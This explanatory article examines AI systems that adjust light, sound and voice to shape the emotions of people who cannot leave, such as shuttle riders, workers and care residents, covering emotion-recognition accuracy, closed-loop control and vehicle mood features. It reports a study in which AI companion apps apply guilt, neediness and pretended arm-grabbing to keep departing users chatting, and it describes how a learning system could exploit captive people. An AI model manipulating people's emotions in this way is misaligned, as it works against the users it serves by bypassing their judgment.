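# Limits on AI systems that shape the emotions of people who cannot leave

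## What it means to shape emotions and to be unable to leave

Some computer systems are used to change how people feel. An operator, such as a carmaker, employer, school or care provider, chooses a target state, which is the feeling or level of alertness the system should produce. The system may then dim a light, slow the music, soften a synthetic voice or assign an easier task. Many of these emotion-shaping systems first estimate the person's feelings from signals such as face, voice, heart rate or posture, which is called emotion recognition. Others act without measuring anything, such as by playing soothing sounds at bedtime.

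The research field behind AI systems that shape emotions is affective computing. Picard's book *Affective Computing* (1997), which laid out the field, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Influencing emotions was therefore part of the field from the start. Picard's later article *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE* (2010) dates the definition to 1995.

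People can usually get away from an influence they dislike by leaving. A customer who finds a shop's music irritating can walk out. Passengers in a moving vehicle, workers on shift, pupils in class and residents of a care home often cannot leave, and these are also the settings where an operator has the most time and the most control over the surroundings.

### Affect, valence and arousal

Affect is the broad word for feeling, including both moods and emotions. Most researchers plot it on two dimensions: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how stirred up or calm the person is.

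In an influential account, *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) argues that at any moment, a person has a single raw feeling that combines valence and arousal. Valence ranges from agony to ecstasy, and arousal from sleep to frenetic excitement. Russell compares this feeling to felt temperature because it is always there, even when unnamed or unexplained, and a person can notice it at will. A mood is such a feeling when it lasts and is not about anything in particular, while an emotion is typically about something. For example, a commuter can be angry at the dispatcher, or just be in a foul mood all morning.

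According to Russell, people have no direct access to the causes of these shifts, so they infer them, sometimes wrongly. A few causes, such as infrasound and ionised air, go unnoticed. More often, people attribute a feeling from one source to another, so that someone in good spirits overrates whatever is in front of them. Russell cites an experiment by Winkielman and colleagues in which people experienced the same subliminally induced feeling as a mood in some circumstances and as a liking for a drink in others.

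Anyone who sets the lighting could therefore raise people's opinion of the company, the lesson or the carer, and those people might never connect their opinion with the light. But Russell says good feeling affects judgment only as long as the person does not attribute it to something else. That is some reason to expect that telling people about the light would weaken the effect, although Russell was writing about psychology in general, not about machines.

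The two dimensions also show how imprecise the instruction "keep them calm" is. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* describes calm as low arousal with pleasure, and sadness and lethargy as low arousal with displeasure. A system that tracked only arousal would therefore score a contented passenger and a dejected one the same. A similar problem arises when researchers rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that "negative affect" runs from distressed to relaxed and "positive affect" from excited to sluggish. *There is no happiness in positive affect* treats the two schemes as complementary. If a designer promises to lower negative affect in this sense, people should be less distressed but could still end up sluggish.

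Reports of arousal also differ between populations. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan, compared what people reported feeling in English and in Japanese surveys. The correlation between the groups exceeded 0.9 for many specific feelings, including fear, amusement and sadness. It was 0.74 for valence and about −0.07 for arousal, which means essentially no agreement on arousal. Perhaps the groups felt much the same but used the scale differently. Either way, an operator who used one group's ratings to set a threshold for "too agitated" would have little justification for applying it to the other.

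### Measuring, responding and changing

Discussions of "emotional AI" tend to conflate different acts. Valcke, Clifford and Dessers report in *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* that the term usually describes technologies whose makers claim they can detect, classify and respond appropriately to users' emotional lives. This description omits influencing emotions, which people who cannot leave have most reason to worry about. The paper also cites a 2019 declaration by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which warned that machine-learning tools can increasingly influence emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally, as well as predict choices.

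Measuring a feeling means estimating it without doing anything else to the person. In a benign example from Picard's 2010 article, engineers measure the frustration a product causes as it happens, so they can find and fix the fault.

A system responds to emotion when it changes what it does based on its estimate, without aiming to produce any particular feeling. Cameras at Piccadilly Lights, the advertising screens in central London, did something similar until September 2018. Valcke and colleagues report that the cameras detected faces in the crowd and estimated age, sex and mood. The operator used the results to optimise the advertising shown to passers-by, who could walk away if they objected.

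In *Extrinsic Emotion Regulation*, Nozaki and Mikolajczak (2019) define regulating another person's emotions as performing an action with the goal of influencing the course of that person's emotion. Because the definition requires a goal, a guest who arrives happy and happens to cheer up a friend has not regulated the friend's emotions. Nozaki and Mikolajczak class this as emotional contagion. The definition also requires an action, which separates regulation from empathy, since a person can share a feeling without acting to change it.

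When the definition is applied to machines, the goal that matters is the operator's. A company that dims its lights to soothe its staff is running an emotion-shaping system, even without a camera, but a company that dims them to save electricity and soothes its staff by accident is not. In Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, which Valcke and colleagues also discuss, the company changed what users saw in their news feeds to find out whether their emotions shifted.

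The definition also covers making people feel worse, and people can regulate others' emotions in either direction for different reasons. Nozaki and Mikolajczak imagine a student who makes relaxed groupmates anxious before a debating competition. The student may want a good grade (an instrumental motive) or may want the others to get one (an altruistic motive). Rattling the opposing team would be antisocial. Someone who saw only the behaviour could not tell the instrumental motive from the altruistic one, and the same is true of calming people. If a system makes people feel better, that is rather weak evidence about whose interest it serves.

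Responding to an emotion and changing it can overlap. A message that a train will be ten minutes late answers a worry and also reduces it. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the operator would keep the message if it soothed nobody. This test follows from the weight that Nozaki and Mikolajczak place on the goal. An operator would keep an arrival time because passengers need it, but would probably drop slow music.

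### An invented example: the employer's shuttle

Suppose an employer runs a shuttle bus between a railway station and its work site. Cameras in the cabin read the riders' faces. When traffic delays the bus, software changes the lighting, background sound and spoken messages to keep the riders calm. Researchers or companies have built or tried something similar to each part of this system.

The software measures, responds to and shapes riders' emotions. It measures them when it logs that riders grew tense on Tuesday. It responds when it announces a new arrival time earlier because riders are tense. It shapes their emotions when it dims the lights and slows the music until their faces relax, checking the effect as it goes. Engineers call this process of adjusting and checking a closed loop.

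The employer might want calm for several reasons. It may make riders more comfortable, give the driver fewer distractions, put staff in a more cooperative temper at the start of the shift, or reduce complaints about the bus. The same dimmed light serves all of these purposes, so a rider cannot tell from it which one the employer had in mind.

The riders on this bus work for the organisation that adjusts its lighting. That organisation pays them, sets their hours and judges their performance, so a rider who objects to the system is objecting to their employer.

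### Exit, and what it costs

Exit means leaving a place or a relationship, or escaping an influence, without more hardship than the person can reasonably bear. A person is captive while exit is impossible, forbidden or too great a hardship. Captivity comes in degrees because the hardship of leaving varies.

British law on deprivation of liberty, a related subject, has recently moved the same way. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of their liberty. 11KBW's *Joanne Clement KC and Zoe Gannon successful in the Supreme Court* (2026) sets out the three elements of a deprivation: confinement to a restricted space for a material period, no valid consent to it, and the state's responsibility for it. From 2014 British courts judged confinement by the "acid test" in *Cheshire West*, which was whether a person was under continuous supervision and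 control and not free to leave. In 2026 seven Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled that decision, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reports. Judges must now apply a multifactorial test, which considers the concrete situation and the whole range of factors in it, according to *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), a note written for those who hear such cases. Deprivation of liberty is far more serious than a slow commute on the shuttle, but the method also suits milder cases, because no single fact about a door or a contract settles how captive someone is.

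People can be unable to leave for physical, legal or financial reasons. On a moving bus, the barrier is physical and nearly absolute until the next stop. The law holds detainees and pupils in compulsory schooling, so a pupil may not leave even if the classroom door is open. Workers may stay because they need the money. Any worker can resign, but two people on the same shift can be captive to very different degrees, because resigning is a realistic option for someone with savings and another job offer and hardly one for someone with rent due on Friday.

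A person's own illness or disability can prevent them from leaving. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to reach the door, find it, or recognise that there is an influence in the room that someone might want to get away from. This last difficulty distinguishes the resident from the bus passenger, who can at least form the wish to leave and act on it later.

These obstacles also combine. No rider can step off while the shuttle is moving. A rider who decides never to board again still has to get to work, and may find that the only way to avoid the shuttle is to quit the job.

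How long people are confined matters as well as how strictly, and a long partial confinement can easily give an operator more influence than a short total one. A rider cannot leave a sealed bus during a twenty-minute trip, but has the rest of the day to feel other emotions and notice the difference. Someone who lives in a care home may spend years under the same programme of light and sound with no such break.

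People who cannot leave a room can sometimes still escape an influence within it. A rider can look away from a screen, but not from the colour of the light that fills a cabin. Sound is also hard to avoid, a problem US courts faced decades ago with radio on streetcars. Headphones help where the rules allow them, which they may not on a factory floor. It is therefore more exact to call a person captive to a particular influence than captive in general. The shuttle's riders are captive to its ceiling lights, but they would not be captive to a seat-back screen with an off switch. Operators can often provide this kind of escape cheaply, without having to let people out.

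### Voice

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing organisation: leaving (exit) and staying to complain (voice). In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a set of second thoughts on the book, Hirschman (1980) admits to having assumed too readily that people can leave without loss or difficulty, and argues that people with nowhere to go use voice with special energy. A 1966 survey of Columbus, Ohio, by the political scientists Orbell and Uno fits the claim. Black residents were more likely to respond to neighbourhood problems with voice than white residents of similar status in similar areas, which Hirschman attributes to housing segregation that made it harder for them to move.

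People who cannot leave rely largely on complaint to press an organisation to improve, whereas others can also leave. Complaint usually begins with annoyance, so a system that calms riders during delays may keep some of them from complaining to the transport manager without making the bus any more punctual. Hirschman also observed that managers tend to encourage whichever reaction unsettles them least. All of this can happen without an employer intending it.

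### Three questions

The shuttle raises three questions that also apply to every real system in a car, a workplace, a school or a care home. One is whether the person is captive, to which influence, for how long, and how hard it is to get away. Another is whether consent can help. The employer could ask riders to sign a form, but a signature from someone who needs the shuttle to reach a job is weaker evidence of agreement than one from a tourist. Courts can also accept consent from people who might seem unable to give it. According to the 39 Essex Chambers (2026) summary of the 2026 judgment, the Supreme Court decided that people who lack the mental capacity to decide about their residence and care can still give a consent that takes their situation outside Article 5.

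The remaining question is whether the influence is manipulative, which roughly means that it works by bypassing or misusing a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this one. Giving a rider an honest arrival time is not manipulative even if the rider cannot get off, and a shopper who is free to leave can still be tricked.

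## How an emotion-shaping system works, and what changes without exit

Throughout a trip, the shuttle's software reads the riders' faces, estimates how the riders feel, compares the estimate with the target state, chooses a change to the light or sound, and then reads the faces again.

*MindMelody* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with the same steps. Electrodes on a listener's scalp record brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and a neural network converts the recording into two numbers, valence and arousal. A language model then uses a small library of music-therapy guidance to write a plan for the tempo, instruments and loudness. A music generator produces a clip from that plan, and the cycle repeats with a new EEG recording.

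### The loop in symbols

Let eₜ stand for the estimated feeling in round t, and g for the target state. The gap between them is

rₜ = g − eₜ

MindMelody does not try to close the whole gap at once. Its target for the next round is

eₜ + αrₜ

where α, the step size, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose arousal runs from 0 (asleep) to 1 (frantic), the estimate is 0.8, the target is 0.3 and α is 0.4. The gap is −0.5, so the system aims for 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the next round, measures again, and takes another step down from wherever the listener seems to be.

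The same loop can be a reinforcement-learning problem, in which software learns from rewards which actions to take. In each round the software observes eₜ, takes an action aₜ (dim the lights, slow the music, do nothing) and receives a reward Rₜ. It learns a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to every estimate, so as to make the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

as large as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An obvious choice of reward is Rₜ = −|g − eₜ₊₁|, which is highest when the next estimate lands on the target.

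Neither version contains the person's actual feeling, only e, which the software calculates from signals. The operator chooses g and R. Most existing systems are simpler than the second version. According to *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most affective-computing systems perceive and then respond, and are not closely tied to methods that optimise long-term outcomes under safety constraints. In a simple system, a designer writes the rule "if tense, dim the lights" and can be asked to defend it, whereas a learning system derives its own rules, including some that no designer would have written.

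### Where each step can fail

The estimate can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that their network classified valence correctly 76.8% of the time and arousal 72.4% of the time, on a standard set of recordings from 32 people watching music videos. Its agreement scores were 0.43 for valence and 0.39 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. These are respectable results for EEG, but in many rounds the system will still adjust the music to a feeling the listener does not have.

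Errors in the estimate also affect measurements of whether the system works. In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues measured improvement by estimating the listeners' feelings from EEG again. Estimated valence rose by 0.22 with MindMelody and by 0.18 with a playlist chosen by a person. Listeners also rated MindMelody slightly more helpful, at 4.18 against 4.01 out of 5. These ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on the estimator. A learning system that is rewarded for its own estimates has a worse problem, since anything that moves the estimate will earn the reward. If the shuttle's riders habitually kept their faces blank for the camera, the software would score that as calm.

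To choose an action, a system must predict what will change the feeling. In *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing*, Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt (2026) built a filter that adjusts colour, contrast and sharpness in phone videos to make them less stirring, as a gentler alternative to screen-time limits. It calculates each adjustment in 3.7 milliseconds, compared with about 80 seconds for an earlier method, so it can run on live video. In a study with 54 people, the edited images lowered viewers' reported arousal about as much as turning the pictures grey, and viewers thought they looked better. However, for each point of change the researchers requested, a computer model's estimate of the image's arousal moved by only about 0.28 points. The filter also never measures the viewer's response, so it has no closed loop.

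General-purpose AI models are still weak at predicting how videos make viewers feel. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested them with questions about single videos and questions comparing two videos. Guessing would score 40% on either kind. GPT-5.4 answered 67% of the single-video questions correctly. The comparison questions are closer to what an operator faces when choosing between two soundtracks, and on those GPT-5.4 scored 49% and the best model 54%.

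The new measurement can miss the action's effect on the person. In *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It* (Argasiński, 2026), 20 volunteers in virtual reality treated the victims of a bus crash while software staged six upsetting events, including an explosion and a miscarriage. The volunteers' reported valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they felt) fell sharply after every event, but their reported arousal did not detectably change. Sweat and heartbeat sensors responded only to the most startling events, which were not the ones the volunteers found most powerful.

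According to Argasiński, closed-loop systems almost always use arousal to guide their responses, so such a system could upset someone badly and detect very little. The study was small and used cheap sensors, and its statistics cannot rule out a modest change in arousal. It also used only unpleasant events, so the result may not apply to soothing.

Finally, the target can serve the operator instead of the person. No step in the loop checks the target, g, so greater accuracy is good only when the target is good. If the employer wants riders too placid to complain, a more accurate camera will just make them placid sooner.

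### How accurate is emotion recognition?

The modern debate starts with *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the common belief that a scowl shows anger, a smile shows happiness, and so on. For a scowl to reveal anger, angry people must usually scowl (reliability) and people who are not angry must rarely scowl (specificity), as the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review explains.

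The evidence for reliability was weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in 22% of emotional events on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. There was little evidence for specificity because few studies reported how often people made the face without having the emotion. Bodily signals were no better. For example, when people are angry, the electrical conductance of their skin may rise, fall or stay the same.

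Software could already detect fairly well which facial muscles had moved. It matched expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed pictures, but less than 83% of the time on everyday ones. The difficulty was inferring emotion from those movements.

Cowen and three other psychologists were less pessimistic. In an article published alongside the review, they argued that people express more than 20 emotions through face, voice and body together, and that large-scale machine learning could map them. Multimodal models, which process images, video and sound as well as text, are in some ways a test of that hope.

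Results so far are mixed. In *Chehre*, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked 203 people to act out 40 emojis, transferred the movements to synthetic faces, and had about 30 viewers label each of 2,111 clips from a short list of options. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the viewers' top-rated label for 43.5% of the clips, and GPT-5.6-Terra for 42.7%. Both reached about 60% on the 300 clips that viewers found least ambiguous. But the viewers did not agree much with one another either, scoring 0.305 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

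Some tests may make the models look worse than they are. An earlier benchmark, in which four psychology experts rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits on 40 emotions, found that models on average did not reliably do better than guessing. Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, points out that the benchmark made models write their ratings as text, and that one of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face. Hallmen reports that better measurement moves models from below the level of agreement between experts to above it. This is real progress, but the standard was easy to meet because the experts agreed little on most of the 40 emotions.

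*Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, found that general models without further training do worse than models built to recognise emotion in video, and that tuning the general models for emotion narrows the gap. Newer models will probably match human labels more closely.

When onlookers label an emotion, however, they are judging how someone looks, and a generated portrait has no feelings for the label to match. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) criticise their own field in *Faking It Isn't Making It* for relying on posed faces and for confusing outward expression with inner feeling.

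*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on onlookers' labels of speech against what speakers said they felt. On unscripted monologues, the arousal ratings from a model that used the audio had an agreement of 0.48 with onlookers' labels, on the same scale used for MindMelody, but only 0.03 with the speakers' own reports. Valence was somewhat easier to predict, with most models scoring around 0.3.

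The models did much better when people talked about something that mattered to them, with agreement on valence of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. When the subject mattered little to the speaker, agreement on the monologues was close to zero. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model to judge what mattered, so the exact boundary is uncertain. Even so, the pattern suggests that an operator would struggle to monitor everyday moods on a commuter bus, where most of what people say is not very important to them.

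Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that operators cannot solve the problem by acting only when the software is confident. Some disagreement among people who label emotions would remain however many took part, so a confident label can still fail to capture what one person's feeling means. Inoshita concludes that the person who has the feeling should have the final say about its meaning. In the loop, that would mean letting people correct e, which neither formula provides for.

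### Why most "angry" readings can be wrong

Accuracy figures can mislead even when they are correct, because they don't show how rare the emotion is. Suppose 5% of the shuttle's riders are angry, and its software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of angry riders, and a specificity of 80%, so it leaves 80% of the other riders unflagged. All three numbers are hypothetical, and the sensitivity and specificity are probably too high.

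Out of 1,000 readings, 50 come from angry riders, and the software flags 40 of them. The other 950 come from riders who are not angry, and it wrongly flags 190 of those. That makes 230 "angry" readings, of which 40 are right:

40 ÷ (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

About five out of six flags are therefore false. The software is 80% accurate overall, but it would be 95% accurate if it never flagged anyone. For even half of the flags to be right, it would need a specificity of almost 96%. The false-positive figures missing from the older research matter because a buyer who knows only how often a system catches anger cannot do this calculation.

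Taking two readings before acting helps if their errors are independent. The software would then flag 32 angry riders and 38 others, so 46% of flags would be right. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a rider whose resting face looks like a scowl will look that way in both readings and on later days.

The harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. Dimming the lights for a contented rider who is trying to read is a small nuisance. The error is more serious if the employer keeps the emotion data, or if this happens to the same rider every day and they have no other way to travel.

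### What exit does to the calculation

Operators normally have a reason to avoid annoying people, which is that annoyed people leave. A simple model shows what happens when they cannot. Suppose an action brings the operator a benefit B, but the person leaves because of it with probability q, and losing that person costs the operator L. The operator does best by choosing the action with the highest value of

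B − qL

Suppose B is 3 and L is 50. If the action drives away 10% of people, it is worth 3 − 5 = −2, and a sensible operator drops it. If only 0.5% can or will leave, the same action is worth 3 − 0.25 = +2.75. The action breaks even when the share of people who leave, q, equals B ÷ L, or 6%. These numbers are made up for illustration.

People dislike the action just as much in both cases. Their dislike enters the formula only through q, so when q falls, the operator has less reason to care about it. This can happen without malice. A learning system whose reward drops when people leave would find by trial and error that unwelcome actions reduce its reward less in a captive population, even if no one had told it that these people could not leave.

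When customers walk out, the operator also learns that something is wrong, whatever the emotion estimates show. Nobody can walk out of the shuttle, so the software's readings may be the only regular evidence of how riders feel about the software.

Other pressures can partly substitute for exit. If a regulator imposes a fine of 50 with probability p, the action in the example is worth 2.75 − 50p, which is negative when p is above 5.5%. Fines require inspectors who can detect a gradual change in lighting and find out its purpose. Reputation works when people who still have a choice, such as families comparing care homes or job seekers, hear about the problem. It puts little pressure on a school with a fixed catchment area.

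Voice works when a complaint reaches someone who can switch the system off and has a reason to. Workers who can strike have something close to a collective exit, which raises both q and L, while a single rider has much less leverage.

The size of L also varies. An employer would hesitate to annoy an engineer who took a year to recruit, even if that engineer is unlikely to resign. Some operators also care about the people in their charge, so they already count harm to those people against the action. The model covers cases without any such restraint.

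### When people can leave: companion apps

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, are a useful comparison because their users can close them at any time. Most of these apps earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what the apps do when a user says goodbye.

In three sets of conversations with chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye, and people who had chatted for longer were more likely to say one. The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said it was leaving. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six kinds of emotional pressure, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), neediness, and hints that the user would miss something.

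Five of the apps applied such pressure in 37.4% of replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, did so in none. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium add-ons at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping people. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the other companies intended the behaviour or it emerged from training.

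An experiment with 1,161 US adults tested whether pressure to stay works. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The companion's reply was chosen at random from six options, a neutral farewell and five kinds of pressure to stay. Participants could then leave by clicking a prominent button or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
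|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 seconds | 0.23 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 41.7 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demanding an answer | 55.1 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63.3 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 seconds | 3.60 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people longer than the neutral farewell did, and enjoyment did not explain why. The hint of something more to say kept people by making them curious. The other replies often made people angry, and they wrote back to object. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a pressuring reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. People stayed about a minute longer in a single paid session, so the experiment does not show how such messages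 affect someone who hears them every night.

A further experiment, with 1,137 people, bears directly on q. Participants read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the pretended grab and 70 after the needy message. After the "one more thing" message it was 43, no different from the neutral reply, even though people rated that message as more manipulative. Companies that use the cruder tactics therefore risk losing customers, but the most effective tactic does not appear to add to that risk. Participants were answering about an imaginary app, and their actual behavior may differ.

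The freedom to leave is evidently a weak protection against influence that people do not much mind. It also gives companies that can lose their users a motive to make leaving hard. The shuttle's operator does not need to persuade riders to stay on a moving bus, but it could adopt something as unpopular as the needy message or the pretended grab without losing those riders.

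## How vehicles change the mood of drivers and passengers

Ordinary cars already contain most of the equipment that the shuttle's software needs, so a company that wants to shape moods may need little more than new software. Carmakers added coloured lighting, climate control and massaging seats for comfort, and cameras facing the driver largely for safety.

### Sensors that safety law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, requires motor vehicles to have two systems that monitor the driver, one to warn of drowsiness and the other to warn of distraction. The distraction warning became mandatory for all new cars and vans on 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

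Neither system has to work out how the driver feels. The drowsiness warning infers alertness from vehicle systems such as the steering. According to the European Union's rules for it, fatigue plays a part in an estimated 10–25% of road crashes. The distraction warning follows the driver's gaze. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require it to sound when the driver has looked down, for instance at their lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. The annexes allow manufacturers to use a camera but forbid the system to identify the person. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

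The Regulation also bars the two systems from recording continuously or keeping more data than they need. They must delete the data immediately after processing and may never share them with third parties. The Regulation's term for this, "closed-loop system", means that the data stay inside the system. It does not refer to the cycle of measuring and adjusting described earlier.

These restrictions apply to the two warning systems, not to the camera itself. If a carmaker used the same camera to estimate moods, the driver would have to rely on other laws, including the EU's AI Act, which does not count fatigue as an emotion. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* describes the camera as the most contentious of the new requirements, welcomed by safety researchers and distrusted by privacy advocates.

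The mandate also covers only drivers. It would explain a camera pointed at the shuttle's driver, but the employer would have chosen to add the cameras pointed at the riders.

### What carmakers sell, and what they only show

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's head of generative AI for cars, Sri Subramanian, told an audience to "think of the car as having a soul". The Star's *At CES, auto and tech companies transform cars into proactive companions* (2026) reports the example, in which a girl climbs into the back seat and the car recognises her, knows it is her birthday and plays her favourite song. The car would need a camera and a calendar to do this, but not emotion recognition.

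The mood features that people can buy are simpler. Genesis sells its G90 saloon with a "Mood Curator", which coordinates music, scent, lighting, curtains and massage in four modes: vitality, delight, care and comfort. According to HotCars, the owner chooses a mode from a menu. Lincoln's similar feature, Rejuvenate, is meant for a break in a parked car.

*Affective Automotive User Interfaces*, a review by Braun and colleagues (2021), describes older examples. BMW offered a programme of light, shading, music, fragrance and massage for tired or stressed drivers. Mercedes-Benz offered a ten-minute programme to energise the driver. It came closest to a closed loop because it could reportedly adapt to data from a fitness tracker. The Chinese carmaker Nio offered NOMI, a digital assistant meant to charm the people in the car by being cute.

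With most of these features, the person in the car asks for the mood. Cars that detect an emotion and adjust the cabin unprompted have so far appeared mainly as prototypes, research projects and patents. *Kia to unveil future autonomous car that can read a passenger's emotions* (Billington, 2018) previewed a system, before its showing at CES, that Kia built to read a passenger's emotional state and adapt the cabin to it. According to Automotive Interiors World, the parts supplier Antolin has a research project called Genius that would change lighting, sound or smell automatically. GreyB's *What If Your Car Could Feel Your Mood?* summarises a General Motors patent for a car that would combine cameras, microphones and body sensors to detect emotion, and could respond by changing the music or suggesting a new route.

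Poor accuracy is one reason for the delay. In 2021, Braun and colleagues judged emotion detection too unreliable to intervene confidently while someone is driving, and expected affective products in five to ten years. Jiasheng Zhang (2026) finds in *Driver Emotion Recognition and Regulation Based on Artificial Intelligence* that the use of emotion recognition in driving still lags well behind the recognition methods.

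### Experiments with light and voices

Researchers cannot ethically anger people and then have them drive in traffic, so they mostly use simulators and parked cars. In *Detecting and Influencing Driver Emotions using Psycho-physiological Sensors and Ambient Light* (2019), Hassib, Braun and colleagues put 12 people in a stationary BMW facing a projected motorway. After watching gloomy music videos, each person did four six-minute drives, one on an easy road and three in stressful traffic. One stressful drive had no added light, one had blue light along the dashboard, and one had orange light there. A headband recorded brain activity and a chest strap recorded heart rate.

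The software scored 78.9% for valence and 68.7% for arousal when it used the brain signals. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers trained and tested the software on the same people, and some people's answers were easier to predict because they varied so little. Three people never reported two of the four levels of valence, and another reported only one level throughout.

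A stranger's emotions are harder for a car to recognize. In *Emotion-Aware In-Car Feedback* (2024), a simulator experiment with 21 people, the best face-reading model scored 0.92 out of 1 on people it had trained on, while the best model for people it had not seen before scored 0.63. A private car's system can be trained on its owner's face over years, but a taxi or shuttle carries strangers.

Hassib and colleagues turned the lights on for 30 seconds of every minute, regardless of the readings. They therefore tested detecting drivers' feelings and influencing them with light, but not a system in which the readings control the light. Drivers rated their feelings slightly more pleasant with the light, at 52 to 53 on a 100-point scale, compared with 48 without it.

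The light's effect on driving is harder to interpret. Over whole drives, it made no significant difference to how much the car's position in the lane varied, which is the usual measure of lane-keeping. The variation was 47 to 49 cm in every condition, but it fell to 28 cm during the stretches with the light on. Drivers may have steered better with the light on and worse once it went off, but shorter stretches also tend to show less variation, whatever the lighting.

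Nobody had told the drivers what the orange light was for. Several took it as a warning or a criticism of their driving, and one person felt watched. Braun and colleagues attribute any improvement in driving to attention rather than a change in mood.

Another experiment by Braun's team found contrary evidence. Sixty BMW employees made themselves angry or sad by recounting a personal experience while driving a simulator. The car then responded with coloured light, an emoji showing their mood, a neutral voice offering the radio, or a voice that sympathised before offering music. The light worsened lane-keeping, especially for angry drivers, and about a third of participants found the light disturbing.

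People liked the sympathetic voice best, although the team had expected drivers to prefer the light because it was subtle and would feel less patronising. The voice also brought the largest drop in anger and sadness, but the differences between the approaches were not statistically significant. The emoji was the least popular, and according to the review, reflecting a bad mood back at people can make it worse.

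Some of the improvement in such experiments would happen anyway. Induced emotions wear off after about two to seven minutes, according to Braun and colleagues. In *Emotion-Aware In-Car Feedback*, people watched a film clip and then drove with coloured light, music or a vibrating seat. With all three kinds of feedback, typical valence (how positive people felt) rose from 2 to 3 on a 5-point scale after a sad clip and fell after a funny one. Feelings returning to normal on their own would produce the same pattern, and the experiment had no drive without feedback to rule that out. In 46% of responses, people had not noticed any coloured light.

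### Experiments that combine several senses

Commercial features usually change several things at once, and some experiments do the same. *Modulation of Driver's Emotional States by Manipulating In-Vehicle Environment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested 48 drivers in a real car. Its "mood-modulator" had four modes combining light, music, scent, ventilation and rear curtains, much like the feature Genesis sells. The drivers watched upsetting film clips and then experienced one mode. All four modes raised valence and moved arousal in the intended direction. The valence result has the same weakness as MindMelody's, because it came from software reading each driver's brain signals.

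Maillant, Jallais and Dabic (2026), in *Which method do you prefer to calm down?*, tried to calm angry people in a simulated automated car. One of the three researchers works at Valeo, a car-parts supplier. They divided 36 participants into three groups and made two of the groups angry. One angry group then received calm music, their own photos, and green light that gave them unconscious feedback on their bodily state. That group felt better and its bodily signals improved, but its driving did not change in any specific way.

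In *Driving Beyond Just Safety* (2025), a study of boredom that Ford helped to fund, 26 people sat in a stationary Lincoln Navigator and watched a monotonous video of driving at night. After 15 minutes they received eight minutes of blue light, energetic music, a scent called "Violet Cashmere", cool air and seat vibration.

Alertness and mood rose, and heart rate fell. The stimulation seems to have restored the alertness and mood that the dull video had reduced, since people had been more alert and cheerful at the first survey than just before the stimulation. All the measures returned to their earlier levels within 12 minutes after the stimulation ended. Everyone received all five stimuli together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the changes.

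Ford also worked with Purdue University to test Rejuvenate itself. The study had 43 participants, according to Ford Authority (2025). They completed stressful mental tasks in a parked Lincoln and then rested with Rejuvenate, with an unscented version, or with neither. Purdue University's *Reimagining Relaxation* reports that heart and brain measurements showed stress fell more with the feature than without it.

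Lincoln now advertises that 98% of participants preferred the experience. They were comparing it with having no relaxation feature, so a buyer cannot tell from the figure whether it is better than reclining the seat and listening to the radio for ten minutes. Ford's charitable arm funded the research, and Ford engineers were among its authors.

### Better moods and safer driving

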